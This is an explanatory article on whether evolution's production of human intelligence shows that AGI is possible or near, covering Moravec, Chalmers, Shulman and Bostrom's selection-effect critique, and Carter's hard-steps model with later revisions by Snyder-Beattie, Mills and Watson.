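# Can evolution or engineered search produce artificial general intelligence? The evolutionary argument and its critics

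## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system that matches or exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. The evolutionary argument for AGI starts from the premise that natural selection produced human intelligence with no plan and no understanding of the result. Since people can plan and understand, proponents conclude that people should be able to produce something comparable, and in far less time than evolution took. Some writers also infer that AGI could come about without anyone understanding or intending it.

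The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He surveyed octopuses, crows, dolphins and elephants, found that clever behaviour had evolved separately in several lineages, and concluded that these cases should give "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared the problem to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and once engineers had engines with enough power for their weight, they surpassed animal flight within a few decades. Moravec wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and in his view artificial intelligence still lacked the equivalent, which was enough computing power.

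Birds show that flight is possible, but not that people will manage it soon. Moravec based the words "in short order" on a separate estimate that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of about a million, a gap he thought electronics could close in a decade. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, reworked the passage and promised only a time span like that of other technological achievements. He also stated the premise he had left unstated before, that if something evolved naturally, then designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. This was false of the technology of 1978, since no engineer could build a living cell from raw chemicals. It is plausible if it refers to technology at some unspecified date, but then it gives no date. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, still put the shortfall at a factor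 of a million, now comparing a personal computer with a human brain, and allowed two or three more decades.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) appeared within weeks of the original essay. It is unsigned, but the file carries the initials of John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser. It objects that the ideas of the day were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. This fits Moravec's recollection in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and the missing part was theory. The flight comparison can't settle this dispute, because birds show that a solution exists but not how much of an engineer's shortfall is power and how much is knowledge.

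The *Comments* also respond to Moravec's suggestion that neural networks must be a good way to build minds because animals have them, remarking that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution." The remark applies beyond neural networks, since every design that evolution reaches has to come through a line of ancestors that survived and reproduced, while an engineer's drafts are under no such restriction. This is a reason for caution about copying brains, but it gives no reason to think engineers will do worse than evolution. If anything, it suggests they have more designs to explore.

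### Selection in nature and in a program

Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ from one another, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The more successful variants then become more common, and the effect accumulates. A variant that leaves 1 per cent more offspring than its rival increases relative to it by a factor of 2.7 in a hundred generations and about 21,000 in a thousand. The process requires no foresight, and it does not favour a trait for benefits that would come only in the distant future.

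An evolutionary algorithm is a program designed to do the same thing. It copies candidate solutions with changes, scores them using a rule called the fitness function, keeps the better ones and repeats. In a toy problem, the candidates are strings of eight bits and the fitness function counts the ones, so the best string is 11111111, with a score of 8. The program starts with five random strings. In each generation it keeps the two highest scorers, makes three copies in total from them, and flips one randomly chosen bit in each copy.

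| Starting strings | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| 11000111 (score 5) | 11000111 (5, kept) | 11100111 (6, kept) |
| 10110010 (4) | 10110010 (4, kept) | 11000111 (5, kept) |
| 01100100 (3) | 11100111 (6, new) | 11110111 (7, new) |
| 00101000 (2) | 01000111 (4, new) | 11100110 (5, new) |
| 00010000 (1) | 00110010 (3, new) | 11001111 (6, new) |
| Average 3.0 | Average 4.4 | Average 5.8 |

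No one specified which bits the program should flip, and three of the six changes made things worse. The average still nearly doubled because the program discarded those changes and built on the successful ones.

The problem is easy, though, because every additional one raises the score, so a path of small improvements leads from any starting string to the best one. If the fitness function instead gave 11111111 a score of 1 and every other string a score of 0, a string with seven ones would score no better than a string with none, and the program could only guess. Guessing works with eight bits, since there are only 256 strings, but with 300 bits there are about 2 × 10^90, more than any computer will ever get through. How hard a problem is for selection therefore depends heavily on whether partial solutions score higher than complete failures. Much of the argument about intelligence is about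 whether the route to the human brain was more like the first case or the second.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, works differently. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, w, and its error is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the error is 9. An evolutionary algorithm would try some nearby values and keep the best. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the error at the current point, here −6. Because the slope is negative, raising w will lower the error, and the slope's size is how steeply. Raising w by a tenth of that size, to 0.6, reduces the error to 5.76, and the procedure repeats from there. A large network has billions of such numbers, and gradient descent calculates which way to adjust all of them at once. This requires the error to change smoothly as the numbers change. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score, so it can work on bit strings, where there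 is no slope to calculate. Biological evolution didn't use slopes either, and no one wrote its fitness function. It selected organisms by whether they left descendants.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known short form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, was defending a larger thesis, that machines more intelligent than people will design still more intelligent machines in turn. For that he first needed the claim that there will be human-level AI at all, and evolution was one of his two grounds for it. The argument has two premises:

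- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a slightly lower bar than AGI. Intelligence is defined purely by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether a machine would be conscious.

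Chalmers stipulated that "before long" means within centuries. This was deliberately cautious, as other writers had predicted specific years. The statistician I. J. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

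Chalmers uses "defeater" narrowly, to mean anything that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war would count, and so would a decision to ban the research. He was careful not to define a defeater as anything that prevents AI, since that would make the conclusion close to trivial. The difficulty of the problem is therefore not a defeater. If AGI turns out to be beyond human engineers, the second premise is false even with the clause "absent defeaters", and the argument fails.

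The reason for the second premise is that evolution works without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster. Chalmers himself listed the ways to resist the argument. One could deny that evolution produced intelligence, or say that it did so by a process people can't replicate, because it needed intervention by a superior intelligence, some other non-mechanical ingredient, a history too complex ever to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He still thought the argument made a prima facie case.

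He fixed this by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "produced human-level intelligence" in both premises. Anyone who believes in divine intervention or extraordinary luck must now reject the first premise, and the second is easier to accept.

The repair helps less than it seems to. Almost any biologist would accept the original first premise as fact. The repaired premise is that evolution succeeded without extraordinary luck, which no one can infer from its success alone. The repair also doesn't rule out that evolution's history is unrepeatable. A sequence of events can be mechanical at every step and involve nothing miraculous, yet still be too long and tangled for anyone to run again. Someone who thinks evolution was like this can accept the repaired first premise and still reject the second.

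### Two arguments under one name

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that Chalmers's premises leave open whether engineers would imitate evolution or do something else entirely, and that the two readings need different support.

The argument from problem difficulty treats evolution's success as evidence about the problem, whatever method engineers end up using. In outline:

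- (1′) Evolution produced human intelligence.
- (2′) If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
- (3′) If it is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- (4′) If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
- (5′) Therefore engineers will do it before long.

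The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps (1′) and (2′) and then goes another way:

- (3″) Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as went into producing human intelligence.
- (4″) Therefore evolutionary algorithms will, before long, produce results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence among them.

Both versions depend on (2′), so an objection to it applies to both. "Non-hard" means roughly that small improvements lead all the way from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that most planets with life would evolve such brains. A hard search would succeed only by extraordinary luck. The premise doesn't follow from (1′), because however rare intelligence is, anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved (an observation selection effect). If (2′) fails, the version with evolutionary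 algorithms is directly weakened, since a faithful rerun might have to cover a vast number of planets before one of them succeeded. The argument from problem difficulty loses its evidence that the problem is tractable.

Each version of the argument needs an assumption that the other does not. Rerunning evolution would require very little insight from engineers but a great deal of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the hardware would suffice without enormous savings from better search methods, which they could not estimate. They concluded that a defender of the evolutionary argument has to fall back on the version based on problem difficulty. That version does not depend on computing power as such, but it needs premise (3′), which links what evolution can do to what engineers can do.

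One might accept (3′) out of optimism about human problem-solving in general, or about AI researchers in particular. Shulman and Bostrom did not object to such optimism, but insisted that its support has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. The history of life contains information about the abilities of natural selection, but not about those of AI researchers. If the only reason for accepting (3′) is a prior conviction that researchers will create AGI, the argument assumes its own conclusion.

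The argument is also unnecessary for anyone who believes engineers will soon solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, since that person could assert the conclusion directly. It is useful only to people who trust engineers to solve most problems that evolution can solve without extraordinary luck, but who are unsure whether intelligence required such luck. That position is reasonable and probably common, but it still needs evidence.

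People usually offer flight as evidence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* describes the pessimistic argument as it would have applied to flying machines: birds took billions of generations of billions of individuals, so engineers might have to breed aircraft too, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. Engineers did not have to do this. Flight is relevant, but it is one case, and people chose it after they knew how it came out. A fair test of (3′) would start with a list of things evolution has produced, including the self-reproducing cell as well as the wing, drawn up without regard to whether engineers have matched them. It would then count the failures along with the successes.

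Premise (4′) is less contested, since Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant it. It is weaker than it sounds, because "not extremely difficult" covers anything from a decade's work to several centuries'. The premise also needs something like Chalmers's clause about defeaters, because people can choose not to build something they are able to build.

### Possible, near, or by way of evolution

People who cite the argument often run together three conclusions that need quite different amounts of support.

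The conclusion that AGI is possible requires the fewest assumptions. If a physical process once arranged matter into a system with general intelligence, then matter can be so arranged, and we would need a special reason to think that only biology can do it. This holds however unlikely the process was, even if intelligence arose only once in a trillion galaxies. (1′) is nearly sufficient for this conclusion, provided that the process was an ordinary physical one. The remaining opponents are those who think something non-physical contributes to intelligent behaviour.

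The claim that AGI is near needs much more support, because engineers could be faster than evolution and still take a very long time. According to the Alignment Forum's short entry on the argument, evolution is slow, random and erratic, so intelligent humans with a plan should be much quicker. But nervous systems have existed for somewhat under a billion years, so engineers a thousand times faster than evolution would still need nearly a million years. To finish within a century, they would have to be nearly ten million times faster.

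Moravec arrived at the same figure, ten million, in 2000. He compared the memory of large computers since the 1940s with the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period, and found that computers had grown as much in each decade as brains had in each hundred million years. "We seem to be re-evolving mind", he wrote, at ten million times the original speed. But he was comparing bits of memory with numbers of neurons, which measures growth in capacity and shows little about what anyone had learned to do with it.

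Estimates of when AGI will arrive therefore rely on other evidence. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review forecasting methods, including expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power. They report central estimates in the 2030s from the markets and computing models, and a median of 2047 from the most recent large survey of experts. They define AGI by economically valuable work and warn that the choice of definition alone shifts the dates considerably. Even if these estimates are open to doubt, they support the view that AGI is close better than the Cambrian does.

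According to Shulman and Bostrom, the fact that intelligence evolved implies that running evolutionary algorithms is one way to produce it, but leaves open whether it is the only way or the easiest. Chalmers likewise said that his argument does not show how AI will first be achieved. He listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as candidates, and doubted only direct programming.

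The stronger reading continues to appear. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a preprint that proposes an alternative to current AI engineering, stresses that evolution made the human brain with no objective function, no designer and no gradient descent, and concludes that genuine intelligence has come from a process without "proxy objectives". The history is right, but it shows only that none of these is necessary for intelligence. It does not show whether they are sufficient, or simply quicker, because they played no part in evolution.

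Chalmers came to trust the argument less than he had at first. His *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) answered 26 commentaries on his original article, two of which concerned evolution. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky had suggested that evolution might be too complex to reproduce. Chalmers conceded that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. But he replied that artificial evolution needs to resemble that history only in ending with an intelligent system, and can take quite a different route. He admitted that he had no conclusive argument that this would work within centuries, but said he would be surprised if it did not.

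Chalmers had little to add to the discussion of extraordinary luck in the other commentary, by Shulman and Bostrom. He still thought the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but the doubts about complexity and luck led him to recommend giving it "a secondary role" and relying mainly on the argument from brain emulation.

According to that argument, the brain is a machine, people will become able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be AI. The argument has its own difficulties, chiefly how much detail the simulation would need, but it does not depend on premise (2′). Emulation starts from the existing brain, which people can study even if evolution produced it only once, against enormous odds.

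## What one success on one planet shows

Premise (2′) of the evolutionary argument is that human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. The obvious evidence is that evolution did produce human intelligence on the only planet anyone has been able to study.

Suppose that intelligence evolves on either 1 in 10 of the planets that have life or only 1 in 10^1000. If the universe is large enough, it evolves somewhere in both cases, and the inhabitants of any planet where it does can study their past and learn that evolution produced them. Nobody is present on the other planets to record a failure. Since intelligent observers would find that they had evolved under either hypothesis, they can't use this observation to determine which one is true. Shulman and Bostrom based their critique of Moravec and Chalmers on this observation selection effect.

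The effect does not apply to most facts about evolution. Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrast intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, observers should expect to live on a planet without it, since they could exist without bats. Finding sonar on Earth is therefore evidence that it is not so hard to evolve. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 1 per cent or 100 per cent of inhabited planets have sonar. After discovering bats, they should think the higher figure a hundred times as likely as the lower.

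People did not need flying ancestors, any more than they needed ancestors with sonar, so birds are unbiased evidence that evolution could produce flight. The existence of people is biased evidence that evolution could produce intelligence, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved. This difference weakens the comparison between flight and intelligence. The same bias may affect the evidence from everything people descend from or depend on, including the first cells, nervous systems and even the layout of the Solar System.

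### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether their own existence is evidence of anything, and most of the dispute is between two rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), a person should treat herself as one observer drawn at random from her reference class, the group she counts herself among, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence also favours, other things equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do.

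Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a case they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. The occupants can't see one another, but they know the set-up. One of them discovers that her room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

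Under SSA, she starts at even odds, because before she learns her room number her situation is the same as everyone else's on either outcome. Her number then counts as evidence. If the coin landed heads, all of the occupants are in the first ten rooms, and if it landed tails, only 1 per cent are. The odds become 100 to 1 for heads, a probability of 100/101. (This depends on the reference class. If it contains only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability stays at one half.)

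Under SIA, she should favour tails by 100 to 1 before she learns her room number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning the number shifts the odds towards heads by the same factor, so she ends at even odds.

The same method works for planets. Suppose a universe has 1,000 planets with life, and two hypotheses about it seem equally likely at first. Intelligence evolves on 100 of the planets under the easy hypothesis and on one under the hard hypothesis. Each civilisation has the same population, and the reference class is evolved intelligent beings.

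| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Planets with intelligence | 100 | 1 |
| Share of observers who find that intelligence evolved at home | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 99% | 1% |

SSA leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is the selection effect in formal terms. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of observers and rescales, giving odds of 100 to 1.

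The example assumes one success even under the hard hypothesis. If the universe were so small that it would probably contain no observers under that hypothesis, the existence of any observer would be evidence against it, even under SSA. The selection effect therefore applies fully only if the universe is large enough to make at least one success likely. For odds of 1 in 10^1000, the universe would have to be enormously larger than the part astronomers can see.

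SIA favours easy evolution by a factor that grows with the rarity of intelligence under the hard hypothesis. If that hypothesis gives intelligence a 1 in 10^1000 chance of evolving, the factor is about 10^1000, and hardly any biological evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine evidence that makes hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution. Someone who accepts SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution is not hard.

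SIA favours the view that intelligence evolves easily only up to a point, because it counts only observers whose evidence matches one's own. Humans live on an old planet and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would be in that position, since most would have appeared early and some might have spread to other planets. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not astronomically rare.

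Shulman gives an example that makes the rule look natural. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. Anyone whose phone rings should think tails much more likely. But the people in the directory exist whether or not the show calls them, and they can compare being called with not being called. There is no such directory of people waiting to be born, and the two sides dispute whether existing is like receiving a call.

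Critics think SIA favors theories with many observers too strongly. If a person gives any nonzero probability to the world containing infinitely many observers like herself, SIA raises it to certainty. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add the example of a theory on which every planet has an immense number of copies on "other planes". Nothing supports this theory, yet under SIA it would be hard to refute because it predicts so many observers. They point out that the same reasoning would undermine any scientific result implying a smaller population. A reader in an online discussion of Shulman and Bostrom answered that the problem is careless use of infinity, not SIA. That may resolve the infinite case, but the theory about other planes needs only a very large finite number of copies.

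Anyone who accepts these consequences can accept premise (2′) with almost no fossil evidence. Everyone else needs evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee observers will see, and the dates of evolutionary events might provide it. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but not that it took four billion years.

### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from those four billion years. He compared the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet that stayed habitable indefinitely with the time planets actually stay habitable. The first depends on biology and the second on the nuclear physics of stars, so there is no reason to expect them to be similar. Most likely, evolution typically needs either far less time than it gets or far more.

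Suppose intelligence takes only ten million years to evolve on average, with a constant chance of appearing each year. The probability of it taking four billion years or longer is then about 1 in 10^174. Observers should therefore expect to find themselves on a young planet, but humans appeared on Earth after about four billion years.

Now suppose that evolution needs 100 billion years on average to produce observers. If planets stay habitable for ten billion years, Carter's figure for the Earth, about nine in ten never produce them. On the tenth, observers have to appear within those ten billion years, so it is unremarkable that humans arrived nearly halfway through, on Carter's figures. If the average were a billion times longer, far fewer planets would produce observers, but those that did would produce them just as late. Carter concluded that evolution typically needs much more time than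 a planet's habitable period allows, so intelligence is rare.

The argument works by elimination, so it works only if nothing else could have delayed a normally fast process. Carter wrote that it was "hard to think of any particular reason" for such a delay, but geologists have since proposed several.

### Locks and hard steps

Carter supposed that the improbability came from a small number of hard steps, meaning evolutionary transitions that would each be expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. His later *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) calls such a step "against the odds within the allowed time". The hardest steps need not be the ones that took longest. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), by the economist Robin Hanson, explains why with an example about picking locks.

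Suppose someone has to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random, without remembering which ones have failed. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, so the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. With unlimited time, the times from a single attempt would give a fair idea of which lock was which. But suppose each person has only one hour for all five locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. A typical success might have times of 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two short times probably belong to the two easiest locks. The other three times are similar, although one of those locks is a hundred times harder than another. Replacing one of the three with a lock that takes a million years on average would not visibly change the times of those who succeed, because anyone who took close to the average time to open it would have failed.

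Suppose a single hard step has a small constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. The chance that it has happened by time t is then about λt, and the chance that it happens before the habitable window closes at time T is about λT. If it happens within the window, the chance that it has happened by t is λt divided by λT, or t/T. The rate λ cancels, so among planets where the step happens in time, its difficulty does not affect when it happens.

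With two steps that must occur in order, every ordered pair of moments is equally likely. The pairs in which both moments come before t fill half of a square with side t, so their total probability is approximately λ₁λ₂t²/2. Dividing by the same expression for T leaves (t/T)². For n steps the probability is approximately λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ/n!, and the division gives

chance of finishing by time t, given success by T = (t/T)ⁿ.

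The steps also tend to be evenly spaced. If all n steps happen within time T, they behave like n random points on a line of length T, which divide it into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, T/(n + 1). The last piece is the time the planet has left, so its length is a rough guide to how many hard steps the planet has passed.

Hanson assumed 1.1 billion more habitable years. Counting 4.5 billion years before humans, the window is 5.6 billion years and t/T is 0.8.

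| Hard steps | Chance of finishing by 80% of the window | Average time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 64% | 1.9 billion |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 billion |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 billion |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 billion |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion | 55 million |

The value for seven steps is 0.8⁷ = 0.21, which is Hanson's 21 per cent. The table effectively excludes hundreds of hard steps, so evolution on Earth can't have been a long series of events that were each unlikely on a planetary scale. It is much less informative about small numbers, and one planet is not enough evidence to choose confidently between four steps and two, or even between four and seven.

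Estimates of the number of steps have also changed with forecasts of how long the biosphere will last. Carter originally expected it to last about another five billion years and proposed one or two steps. Climate models later suggested that the brightening Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years, and his 2007 paper raised the count to five or six. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, other researchers have found a best fit of four steps, with as many as twelve falling within a 95 per cent confidence interval.

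### How recent the hard steps could be

For AGI, where in evolution the hard steps occurred matters more than how many there were. A fluke in the last stage of brain evolution might be a serious obstacle, but one in the origin of cells would not matter, because an engineer does not have to evolve a cell before writing a program.

Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split. If the final step was the appearance of human intelligence, effectively at the present, then the earlier steps are scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years, and the chance that one of them fell in the last six million is small.

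| Period | Length | Chance of another hard step, if 4 in all | If 7 in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Since early primates | 85 million years | 6% | 11% |
| Since the Cambrian explosion | 580 million years | 34% | 56% |

The result for chimpanzees is strong. Shulman makes a similar claim about the whole history of primates, but it holds less firmly. The formula rules out almost nothing for the period since the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appear in the fossil record, even though most brain evolution took place in that period.

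Because "at most one" allows for one, the model is also compatible with the change from an ape's mind to a human one having been a fluke that happens on one planet in a trillion. If so, engineers who had built chimpanzee-level AI might still have the hardest part ahead. Shulman considers the case in which the hard steps came early and few or none lie close to humanity. Human-level AI might then follow mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI with little warning. He also points out that an early hard step could have gone unnoticed, for instance if the first nervous systems happened to have an architecture that scaled up unusually well.

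The timing test could miss a fluke of that kind. Perhaps nervous systems appear quickly on every planet with animals, but only one design in a million can develop into a human brain. If the first design to appear takes over the available niches and keeps out the rest, nearly every planet reaches a dead end. On the rare planet that gets the right design, nothing takes unusually long, and the dates look the same as they would if intelligence were easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the existing models can't detect this.

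The standard model also treats a hard step as permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out the organisms that had achieved it. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends the model to let catastrophes undo a transition. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, the successful planets are those where the later steps came in quick succession, before a catastrophe could undo them. Hard steps would then cluster near the present, and the past 500 million years might contain some that nobody has recognised. This weakens the inference that few hard steps were recent, but how much depends on how often catastrophes undo transitions.

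### How hard the steps were

In their models, Carter and Hanson assume that certain steps were hard and estimate how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead started with a fixed list of four transitions and used their dates to estimate how long each would normally take. The transitions were the origin of life, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. In the main version, the Earth becomes habitable 4.2 billion years ago, the transitions happen 3.8, 1.8, 1.2 and 0 billion years ago, and habitability ends a billion years from now.

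The method is Bayesian, so it begins with a prior, a probability distribution representing beliefs held before seeing the dates. This prior is meant to assume as little as possible about the speed of each transition. The expected time ranges from a few minutes, roughly how long fast bacteria take to divide, to 10^19 years, and every factor of ten in between has the same probability. The method then updates the prior using the dates and corrects for the fact that observers exist only where every transition was completed in time.

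The table shows the final probability that the expected times are short enough for a planet like Earth to have a reasonable chance of producing intelligence before it stops being habitable.

| Transitions included | Better than a 1% chance: before the dates | Better than a 1% chance: after | Better than 1 in 10^24: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 30% |
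| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 11% |

There are about 10^24 stars in the observable universe, so with all four transitions the model gives an 89 per cent probability that success is rare enough that Earth may well be the only case in the observable universe.

A transition that took two billion years is very unlikely to have an expected time of a million years, so the dates rule out the fast end of the range but not the slow end. Once the expected time is well beyond the habitable window, a hundred billion years fits the record as well as 10^19 years does, for the same reason that the hardest locks looked alike. The probability of extreme rarity therefore depends on the longest expected time the prior allows.

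Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how low the ceiling on expected transition times would have to be to reverse the conclusion. With three transitions, the ceiling must be as low as 40 billion years to give even a 10 per cent probability that the chance of intelligence is better than one in ten. Raising that probability to half requires a ceiling of about six billion years. They think ceilings this low are unreasonable, because a transition could require a combination of parts that are useless separately. If there are N parts and each can be in two states, a random search has 2^N possibilities to try, as with the 300-bit string. Whether any real transition was like that is a biological question that can't be settled from the dates.

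So the finding that intelligence was not quick and easy is fairly robust within the model, but the figure of "1 in 10^24" comes mostly from the prior. The exact odds make little difference to premise (2′), which already fails at 1 in 1,000. They matter a great deal for any plan to rerun evolution on computers, because the failures might have to be simulated too.

Several discoveries would change the conclusion, most clearly a second, independent origin of one of the listed transitions. The list leaves out multicellular life because it has evolved more than 40 times. Earlier fossils would help less, because even eukaryotes three billion years old would not rule out an expected time of more than a trillion years. The authors acknowledge that adopting SIA would reverse the result.

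The model can also be applied to planets around red dwarfs, small stars that last around a trillion years. The chance of completing n hard steps rises with the nth power of the time available, so even with only two steps, having 200 times as much time as the Earth makes success 40,000 times as likely. If these planets were as hospitable as the Earth, nearly all observers should live on them. Humans don't, so the model implies that something reduces the planets' suitability for complex life by a factor of more than 10,000. Climate scientists should eventually be able to check this.

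### Oxygen instead of luck

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) have reopened the possibility that Carter eliminated. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they propose that there may be no hard steps, and that evolution took so long because the Earth took a long time to become suitable for each new kind of organism.

The paper's main example is oxygen. The atmosphere contained almost none until the Great Oxidation Event, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. The paper estimates from the highest permanent settlements that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, so the air has been reliably breathable for humans for only the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. Eukaryotes need far less, perhaps 0.001 to 0.4 per cent of the present level, but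 even that was probably unavailable for roughly the first half of the Earth's history. Humans would therefore have appeared late even if evolution had moved promptly whenever conditions allowed.

Each candidate step seems to have happened only once. The origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens* each correspond to a single branch of the tree of life. Biologists usually take uniqueness as a sign that a step was improbable, but Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations.

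Other lineages may have made the same transition and died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestor of plants and algae had done so. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a separate origin, and biologists would still describe the transition as unique.

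Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following. Once life had spread across the planet, it could have consumed or outcompeted any new life that arose, and the oxygen it later released destroyed the chemical conditions in which it had started. Humans may similarly have outcompeted their nearest relatives. Either transition could therefore have happened only once without being unlikely.

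Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They concede that the five candidate steps are spaced fairly evenly, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts, and that oxygen explains only when a transition became possible, not how it happened. But they undermine Carter's elimination of fast processes, because a late arrival no longer counts strongly against a fast process that had to wait for its conditions. This removes an argument that intelligence is hard to evolve without giving a reason to think it is easy. Observers would find themselves on a planet where oxygen rose and the transitions followed, no matter how many other planets had oxygen but never developed life that breathed it.

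Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried something like this in their model. They made the last two transitions impossible until oxygen levels had risen and animals had reached land. This made the transitions look much quicker and raised the probability of fast rates, but more than 60 per cent of the probability stayed on rates that give intelligence less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of evolving.

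Oxygen also leaves part of the delay unexplained. The air became breathable for humans about 400 million years ago, but humans appeared only recently. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, they appeared 29 per cent of the way through the period when they could have breathed the air. That timing is unremarkable if one hard step was needed, because such a step could happen at any point in the period. It would be extraordinary for a single chance event that normally takes ten million years. The environmental account must therefore include either further requirements after oxygen or a long series of moderately slow steps between the first land animals and people. Either is possible, and Mills and colleagues list other environmental changes that may have mattered, from nutrient supply to plate tectonics.

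### Watson's reply

In August 2025 the Earth scientist Andrew Watson, who had worked on the hard-steps model for years, published a partial defence of it, *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*. Watson (2025) accepts that slow environmental change held evolution back, but treats this change as a consequence of hard steps, not a substitute for them. Bacteria evolved oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, perhaps by a fluke, and the planet then took around half a billion years to oxidise. After eukaryotes appeared, more than a billion years passed before their descendants had changed the climate and the land surface enough for large animals.

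He put these delays into the model as periods during which the next step can't occur. If they add up to Δ, the expected time of the last step becomes (nT + Δ)/(n + 1). With a window of 5.7 billion years and humans arriving at 80 per cent of it, the original model (Δ = 0) fits best with n = 4. A total delay of 1.5 billion years lowers n to about 2.7. Watson concludes that there were two or three hard steps, including the appearance of humans. His candidates for the others are photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes, though he is less sure of eukaryotes because they appeared fairly soon after the oxygen.

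He also considers an explanation that involves neither luck nor environmental barriers, in which intelligence requires a great many innovations, each taking some time and leading predictably to the next. Intelligence would then evolve reliably but slowly. He prefers hard steps partly because they explain why the total time is so close to the Earth's habitable lifetime, which would be a coincidence under the other explanation.

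Observations of planets around other stars could help decide the matter. If oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step, almost no planet within range of telescopes should have an atmosphere like the Earth's. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should eventually acquire one. Some non-biological processes also produce oxygen, so Watson recommends looking for it together with gases that react with it, such as methane. Such a discovery would count heavily against his version of the model. It would be weaker evidence about human intelligence, which could be a fluke even if photosynthetic life is common in the galaxy.

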